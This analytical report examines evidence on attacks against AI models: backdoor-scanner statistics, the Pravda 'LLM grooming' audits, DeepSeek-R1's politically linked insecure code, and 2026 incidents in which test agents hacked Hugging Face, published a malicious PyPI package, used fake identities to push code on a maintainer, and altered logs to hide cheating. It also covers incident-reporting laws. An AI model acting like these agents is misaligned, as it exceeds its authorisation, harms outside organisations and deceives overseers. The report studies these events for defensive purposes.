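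The detection research supports this conclusion indirectly. Researchers would have good reason to test their methods on a real attacker's model if they had one, but all the results above come from backdoors that researchers planted. Arif and colleagues' list of real incidents in the AI supply chain includes the PyTorch attack and several software flaws, but no backdoor in weights. This is evidence that experts don't know of a case, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

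Researchers publicly release backdoored models, and others with deliberately hidden behaviour, so that other people can test detectors. Conmy and colleagues, for example, released their 56 AuditBench models. A scanner that flagged all of them would be right every time and would have found no attacks. But someone could copy one of the models and upload it under a harmless name, and nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the copy was an experiment or an attack.

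### How much a clean result is worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of backdoored models that it detects. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has a backdoor, s the test's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has a backdoor becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (s = 36/41) and raised no false alarms (f = 0). If the probability that a model is backdoored starts at 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, a clean scan lowers it to about 1 in 8,200. If half of all backdoors were of types the scanner never finds, its overall sensitivity would be 44%, and a clean scan would lower the probability only to about 1 in 1,800. A million random tests that failed to find an exact three-word trigger would leave the probability at practically 1 in 1,000.

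A clean result is therefore only as informative as the test's measured sensitivity to the relevant type of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner had a sensitivity of 88% to backdoors that trigger fixed responses, but the researchers who planted them weren't necessarily trying to evade it. An attacker who has read the published method could build a similar scanner, test the model privately and upload it only once it passes. The scanner's sensitivity to that attacker's backdoors could be well below 88%, and until it is measured, there is no value of s to put into the formula.

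## Two cases of suspect behaviour without proof of intent

Testers sometimes find suspicious behaviour and then have to work out whether anyone planted it. Chatbots have repeated false stories from a network of pro-Russian websites, and a Chinese model has written less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Some commentators have called both cases attacks. There is some evidence of intent behind the websites, but little evidence that they have altered a model. The Chinese model's behaviour seems to come from its weights, but nobody has shown that its developer intended it.

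### What the Pravda audits measured

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concluded that the network was writing for chatbots rather than people.

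NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots. It tested each claim with an innocent question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written to get misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

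Much of the gap comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened. The Harvard study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the question as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious, while the Harvard study counted only answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for its three types of prompt, so we can't tell how often an ordinary question got a false answer. But the wording doesn't explain every false answer. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

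The 5% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, so a different choice of chatbots could have changed the result a lot.

The two audits' results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found links in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 34 of 416 (8%). Only four of those 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

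Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all the links came from prompts about obscure claims, whereas the researchers would have expected successful manipulation to produce links across all types of prompt. But data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, because a data void explains why a chatbot finds a Pravda page but doesn't explain why someone published it. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not it is aiming at them.

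Results from later tests also varied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's test claims. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda among the chatbots' sources in two of 30 queries. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a different outlet under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of the answers used the outlet's material in a way that could help spread it.

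GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported the highest rates. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little mainstream coverage, and the models repeated "contested or false" claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. GDI chose topics that chatbots were likely to handle badly, so the 70% figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

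| Test | Subject | What counted as a hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network | repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from another sanctioned outlet | using its material in a way that could spread it | 16.6% |
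| NDR, 2026 | the Pravda network | citing Pravda as a source | 2 of 30 queries |
| GDI, October 2026 | topics with little mainstream coverage | repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each |

### Whether Pravda pages reached the weights

A chatbot can pick up a false story from a web search or from its training data. When it searches the web, the software adds text from the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model uses that text in its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends once the developer blocks the site. If the page was in the training data, it helped to set the weights, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't undo that. Getting a bad page into a chatbot's search results is therefore closer to search-engine spam than to poisoning its training data.

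NewsGuard wrote that the network had infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) reported that the articles had entered their training data. NewsGuard's report makes the two easy to confuse, because it also discusses how propaganda could saturate training data. At least one of its examples almost certainly came from a web search. The chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, too soon for a model to have been trained on that article and released. Researchers could tell the two routes apart by repeating the prompts with web search turned off, but neither audit reports doing this.

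DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in the archive had risen from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release has roughly two billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of one release.

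That share is tiny, but the laboratory attack described earlier needed only 250 documents. However, those documents taught a model to respond to a special trigger, whereas Pravda articles have to compete with everything else written about Ukraine.

A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model, because developers filter the archive before training. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

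DFRLab couldn't properly test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. DFRLab's claim that Russian and Chinese propaganda has already compromised training data therefore relies on other outlets. Even if a model has learned propaganda, that doesn't prove someone poisoned its training data. RT's website has an estimated 14 million visitors a month, so its article may have entered the model without anyone intending it to.

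The evidence suggests intent but does not prove it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But his role in the network is unclear, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. The network's sites are easy for crawlers to read, but they would also be built that way if the aim were only to rank high in search results. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, wrote only of "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

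Messages or contracts in which TigerWeb or its clients discussed training data would be much better evidence, but TigerWeb and its clients hold those. AI developers know whether they trained on Pravda pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, reports removing the network's domains from the model's data. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and compare their answers with web search off. The comparison would show whether the pages changed the model, but not why anyone published them.

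### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

With DeepSeek-R1, web search can't be the cause. The security company CrowdStrike ran the open-weight model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's own app might add. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of a line about who the code was for. One version was "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times:

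50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts

Another language model judged how secure the code was. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the responses.

When the prompt had no extra line, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the extra line said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

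Chance could explain that result. Each version of the line produced 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate. If the responses were independent, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so chance would produce three or four such gaps. It reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet. These effects may combine results from many versions, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the calculations.

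The 19% baseline may also be the wrong comparison. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, a Tom's Hardware summary of figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post in September 2025, puts R1's rate for an industrial control system at 22.8% when the prompt named no place or group. If that figure comes from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

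The rate was 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State, which is much harder to explain by chance. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects than R1, which also suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. But most governments consider the Islamic State a terrorist group, so poor results for it are weak evidence of a specifically Chinese motive.

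R1's refusals are clearer evidence that political training affected the model. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused to provide it.

CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code may be a side effect of training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

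Tom's Hardware lists other possibilities, including sabotage and a lack of good training examples from places like Tibet. Sabotage is possible, but this would be a poor way to do it. The effect is small compared with most of the laboratory backdoors described earlier. In CrowdStrike's example for a Tibetan financial institution, the code wasn't valid PHP, the programming language the task required, so it might not have run. But a saboteur might want an effect small enough to deny.

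Other accounts were less careful about intent. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, suggests in its headline that the behaviour may be deliberate, which CrowdStrike considered unlikely. The brief also says R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike reported this about the refusals. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance" into a supply-chain vulnerability. A list of attacks compiled from these articles would probably include DeepSeek-R1.

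One attempt to replicate the result failed, though gersonkroiz warns in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that the team's own approach may be the reason. A commenter who examined the data noted that about 85% of R1's code counted as insecure even without the sensitive words. A rise from 85% to 100% would be a relative increase of only 18%, so the test could not have reproduced the 43% increase CrowdStrike reported. The difference between CrowdStrike's 19% baseline and this 85% baseline shows how much the result depends on the tasks and the scoring.

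CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products and advertises them below the report. This is a reason to be wary of its opening claim that the risk rises "by up to 50%", which sounds worse than eight percentage points. Its explanation that the behaviour is an accidental side effect is less suspect, because sabotage would be more frightening.

DeepSeek holds the evidence that could settle the question. Its training data might contain examples that pair Tibet or the Uyghurs with flawed code, and its training logs and internal messages might show whether anyone asked for them. DeepSeek did not reply when The Washington Post asked for comment. According to CrowdStrike, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the Chinese authorities, so regulators may have some of this information too.

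The best test would compare R1 with a copy trained the same way but without the political material. If the copy wrote equally secure code for everyone, the political training would be the likely cause, though DeepSeek might still not have intended the effect. Outsiders could run a rougher test by giving another open model similar political training and checking whether its code became less secure.

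### Strict and loose counting rules

Neither case counts as an attack on a model if the definition requires proof of intent, but both count if it accepts any suspicious behaviour linked to a hostile state. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Pravda network whose title includes the word "Allegedly".

Suppose investigators find ten models that behave suspiciously. Saboteurs altered three of them and the other seven have accidental faults, but investigators can prove intent in only one case. A strict count of proven cases gives one attack and a loose count of all suspicious models gives ten, while the true number among the ten is three. Even the loose count could be lower than the total number of attacks, because it leaves out sabotaged models that nobody has noticed.

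A strict rule requiring proof of intent affects models much more than malicious packages, whose theft of keys or passwords usually shows intent. The rule could leave the count of malicious packages almost unchanged but reduce the count of sabotaged models to zero. Comparing the two counts could then make attacks on models seem rarer than they are.

Guessing intent from a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for proof. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When tested in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. An investigator who judged the developers by these results would have suspected the wrong one.

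Recording the behaviour and the evidence of intent separately would be more useful. The entry for DeepSeek-R1 could then list a reported behaviour with an unknown cause, and an editor could reclassify it if DeepSeek's training records became public.

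## How AI laboratories found their own test incidents in 2026

DeepSeek's training records might show whether anyone meant R1 to write insecure code, but outsiders can't search them. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, searched their own records. All three found that AI agents they were testing had targeted real organisations. These cases are useful evidence about how attacks are discovered because the testers had logs of what the agents did. In most attacks only the attacker knows what was done, and investigators have to work from whatever traces the victim kept.

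The agents were taking security tests. In these tests, a developer gives an agent a practice hacking problem, such as finding hidden text on a simulated network, to learn what the model could do if someone misused it. The developer usually switches off some safeguards because they could hide the model's full ability. Each attempt at a problem is called a run. Nobody told the agents in these cases to attack outsiders, and they seem to have done so only to solve the problem.

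### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

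Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself when a combination of security alerts, which it sorts with a language model, pointed to a break-in. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. By then the company knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who was running them.

Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through. They first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

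Hugging Face checked its own published packages and container images (ready-made copies of programs) and found them clean. For users' public models, datasets and Spaces, it reported "no evidence of tampering". This is a weaker statement, because the disclosure doesn't explain how thoroughly the company had checked the millions of repositories on the site. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), was more definite. It concluded that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently because of their connection to the test, and that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

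Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't mean the intruders lacked the access to release one. OpenAI later reported that its agents had collected 14 users' credentials, which gave write access to Hugging Face. The agents used the site to publish datasets built for the attack, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. Nobody has reported that they altered anyone else's model.

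The timeline is also only as complete as the logs used to build it. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they were using as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs and compared them with its own records. Without the agents' logs, it would probably have known much less about what the agents had touched.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, not to reach its users, so the intrusion wasn't a supply-chain attack, even though Hugging Face is one of the most important suppliers in AI. An incident inside OpenAI was closer to one. Agents replaced a trusted test component in the company's internal software store with their own version so that a machine in the test would load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it.

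### OpenAI's missed warnings

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate an ExploitGym run, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

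OpenAI could have recognised the problem earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the shared software store, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, but the on-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July the security team investigated again because the agents had caused an outage, and security tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not realise that the agents' messages were significant.

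The June alert came 23 days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. During that time, its staff had noticed the activity but had not understood what it was. SolarWinds may also have failed to understand what it was seeing when it investigated a customer's problem.

OpenAI also found more affected outsiders as it kept investigating. On 28 July it reported that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests. It then reviewed millions of past runs. In its technical report of 26 August, it traced the use of exposed Hugging Face credentials back to 13 May, 59 days before the July intrusion. On 26 May, agents had used such credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between that episode and the July intrusion, and Hugging Face had not mentioned the episode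 in its first disclosure.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 past runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days.

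Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. Neither company knew this until the review.

The share of runs with an incident was tiny:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or one run in about 23,500

Spot checks would therefore probably have missed all six. Someone who read 1,000 of these runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

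One of the three incidents took the form of a supply-chain attack. Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole the scanner's credentials, and Claude Mythos 5 used them to get further into the security company's systems.

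PyPI's automated defences removed the package as malicious. But Anthropic had to tell PyPI's team about the incident afterwards, which suggests that nobody there knew an AI test was behind it. Without Anthropic's search, the package would probably have gone unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of other deleted packages. Instead it appears in a roundup of AI-related security incidents from July to September by OWASP, a software-security organisation, which SC Media summarised. The test incident, which affected 15 systems, was small compared with two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June that the roundup also covers, the first of which compromised more than 170 packages.

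Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, three days after notifying the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything, so apart from any legal duty to report, Anthropic was under little outside pressure to disclose. The company described its review as proactive because no victim had complained, but it began the review only after a competitor had disclosed a similar problem.

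Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Google did not confirm an event from May until September, after a press report.

### The UK institute's test

AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The Institute had given them free use of the internet, to match the conditions a human attacker would have, and had turned off the model developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Mythos 5, looked up the project's maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

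The pressure on the maintainer resembles that in the XZ Utils attack, which took more than two years. The Institute's agents did everything between 25 and 28 July, and this haste may have made the agent easier to catch. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it safely in an isolated environment.

The Institute's security team discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when an alert showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the activity might have continued longer. The maintainer would have seen a suspicious proposal from a stranger and couldn't have known that it came from a government laboratory.

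The Institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them:

10 / 122 ≈ 8.2%

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks. The 10 runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. If the first agent had left nothing behind, fewer runs might have gone wrong.

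The Institute's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but differences in the tests and counting rules probably explain most of the gap. The Institute allowed internet access in every run and counted attempts, such as sending a deceptive message. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. The Institute's count might be close to zero under Anthropic's rule, since the most serious attempts failed and the Institute found no resulting harm.

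Outsiders have had little chance to check this account. The Institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, though it planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research had already examined OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic was discussing a review with METR.

| Event | When it happened | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
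|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at three organisations during Anthropic's tests, including the PyPI package | April 2026 onwards | Search of stored logs, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google's event | May | Press report | September, when Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI's agents use exposed Hugging Face credentials | From 13 May | OpenAI's review after the July intrusion | 26 August |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's alerts; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
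| Attempt on an open-source project during the UK institute's test | 25–28 July | Security alert, 28 July | After 30 July |

These events started in April, but they look like a sudden outbreak that began in mid-July when sorted by disclosure date. More capable models may well have caused a real increase during 2026, but the disclosure dates can't show it, because each announcement gave other laboratories a reason to search for incidents of their own.

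### How often GPT-6 Astra attacked in a simulation

After its own incident, the Institute built a simulation to see how often models would behave this way. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). They wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a language model and ran each one five times. In each scenario, the model under test faced a hard security problem that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the websites, computers and open-source maintainers, so the model under test couldn't reach a real system.

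GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5, tested in a smaller set of scenarios, never did. These figures count attempts, some of which the simulated maintainers blocked. They may understate how often the models would have tried, because some runs reached their time limit while the agent was still struggling to create a fake account.

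The 29.2% figure doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which would probably have blocked much of it. They had also designed the scenarios to provoke it, and most people who use GPT-6 Astra don't ask it to solve a nearly impossible hacking problem with no human watching.

A small change in the instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs of these scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A human supervisor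 who answered "no" might have stopped many of those attacks.

The model may also have behaved differently because it suspected that the targets were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of the attacks, though they still consider the behaviour worrying.

To get from a test rate to a rate in ordinary use, we would need to know how often users put the model in a similar situation and how often the safeguards fail. Suppose one session in 100,000 resembles the test and the safeguards stop 99% of attacks. The rate would be

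0.292 × 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 3 × 10^-8

or about three attempts in 100 million sessions. The last two factors are invented, and nobody has published real values for them. OpenAI did find in a different test that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even a rate as low as three in 100 million would produce about 29 attempts in a billion sessions, so a low rate in ordinary use wouldn't necessarily mean that attacks never happen.

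### What a search of stored logs can find

Anthropic's count of these incidents rose from zero to three because someone searched its existing logs. The search took two days and was possible only because Anthropic had kept the logs. If it had deleted its test records after 60 days, it would have had none from before 24 May, including those of the April incidents. The victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks, so they would have been unlikely to report them.

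Anthropic had the logs and could have run the same search in May or June, but it had no particular reason to suspect a problem until OpenAI's announcement. The Institute has since begun auditing its own past tests for similar behaviour. Laboratories that haven't searched may still report no incidents, but such a report is much weaker evidence that none occurred than one from a laboratory that has searched.

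A search also finds mainly what it is designed to look for. Anthropic looked for tests that should have been cut off from the internet but weren't. The Institute's agents were allowed to use the internet, so a search like Anthropic's might have missed them. OpenAI could reliably detect the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion only after improving its monitoring with hindsight. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how many incidents its search missed. If it caught only half of the affected runs, the true number would be about 12 rather than six.

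Logs may be unreliable if an agent can change them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated on a test. Investigators could see this because the models described it openly in their written reasoning, which OpenAI also keeps. A human intruder leaves no record of their reasoning, and the intruder behind the second LiteLLM compromise, seven months after the March attack, also deleted workflow records.

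This method can therefore reveal accidents at laboratories that record their own agents, but it won't find most deliberate attacks. A criminal who plants a backdoor in a model doesn't share the training logs, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no logs for the model's developer to search. The closest equivalent for deliberate attacks would be for Hugging Face or PyPI to search their own upload histories, including files they have removed.

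## What reporting laws and incident databases capture

OpenAI and Anthropic made their test incidents public largely by choice. A growing number of laws require companies to report serious incidents, so the public record should come to rely less on such choices. The size of that effect depends on which events the laws cover and who can read the reports.

Two hypothetical cases help compare the rules. In the first, the poisoned library, an attacker tampers with a package that AI developers use, and for an hour it steals credentials from the companies that install it. In the second, the backdoored model, a company downloads a model from a hub and builds a product on it. Months later a researcher shows that the weights contain a backdoor, but nobody knows of any harm.

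The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Threshold | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Provider to national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | An AI system's failure leads to death or other serious harm | No |
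| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Developer to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturer to national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Vulnerability in active use by attackers, or severe incident | No, but the manufacturer must inform affected users |
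| EU NIS2 directive | In force through national laws | Larger organisations in important sectors to national authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Severe disruption, loss or damage, actual or possible | Usually not |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Only an anonymous annual summary |
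| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models to a new state office | 72 hours | Close to California's | Only annual reports by the state |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Not final | Covered companies to the federal agency CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Substantial cyber incident | No |
| US securities rule | In force | Listed companies in a public filing | Four business days after deciding the incident is material | Important to a reasonable investor | Yes |

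All the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, or later, when it decides how serious the incident is, so an attack that nobody notices doesn't trigger one. The laws can therefore raise the share of noticed attacks that someone reports, but they do much less about unnoticed ones.

### Cybersecurity laws and the poisoned library

The Cyber Resilience Act fits the poisoned library best. It covers most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, and its reporting duty has begun (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code getting into the product or running on a user's system. A library that steals passwords meets this test even if nobody can name a victim. The manufacturer must notify a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, the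 EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to the information site cyberresilienceact.eu.

But much AI software comes from volunteers and foundations, and the Act covers open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a business. PyTorch belongs to a non-profit foundation, which would probably count as an "open-source software steward". ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the reporting system only "once applicable", whereas manufacturers have had to use it since September. If a package like torchtriton appeared today, the PyTorch team might have no duty to report it under this law.

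LiteLLM's developer sells a paid version, so it may well count as a manufacturer. The new duty began after the March attack and 40 days before the October one. If the law applied, the developer had 24 hours from learning of the October attack to send an early warning. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because these notifications are confidential. According to the European Commission, the response team (CSIRT) that receives a notification can also delay passing it on to other countries' teams in exceptional circumstances, if it has cybersecurity reasons.

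NIS2 applies to companies that install the library if they are medium-sized or large and operate in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Many member states were late in passing the national laws that put it into effect. A power company that lost its cloud keys and replaced them within the hour might reasonably decide that the theft was too minor to report. If the thieves had first used the keys to explore its systems, it would probably have to report. The bank from the opening example would follow DORA, a separate EU law for financial firms. If the thieves took personal data, the EU's data-protection law would usually require another report within 72 hours.

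Congress passed the main American counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but its final rule is still waiting for approval. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, CISA encourages most companies to report incidents but doesn't require it.

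CIRCIA could bring in many reports. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The proposal includes unauthorised access through a compromised supplier among reportable incidents, so a serious theft through the poisoned library could qualify. Covered companies would also have to preserve records of a reported incident, which would help investigators only if the company recognised the incident before deleting its logs.

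CISA could also connect victims who don't know about each other. On 9 November it released a more detailed reporting form that uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for describing what attackers do. If 50 companies describe the same kind of theft in the same terms, an analyst is more likely to trace the thefts to one library.

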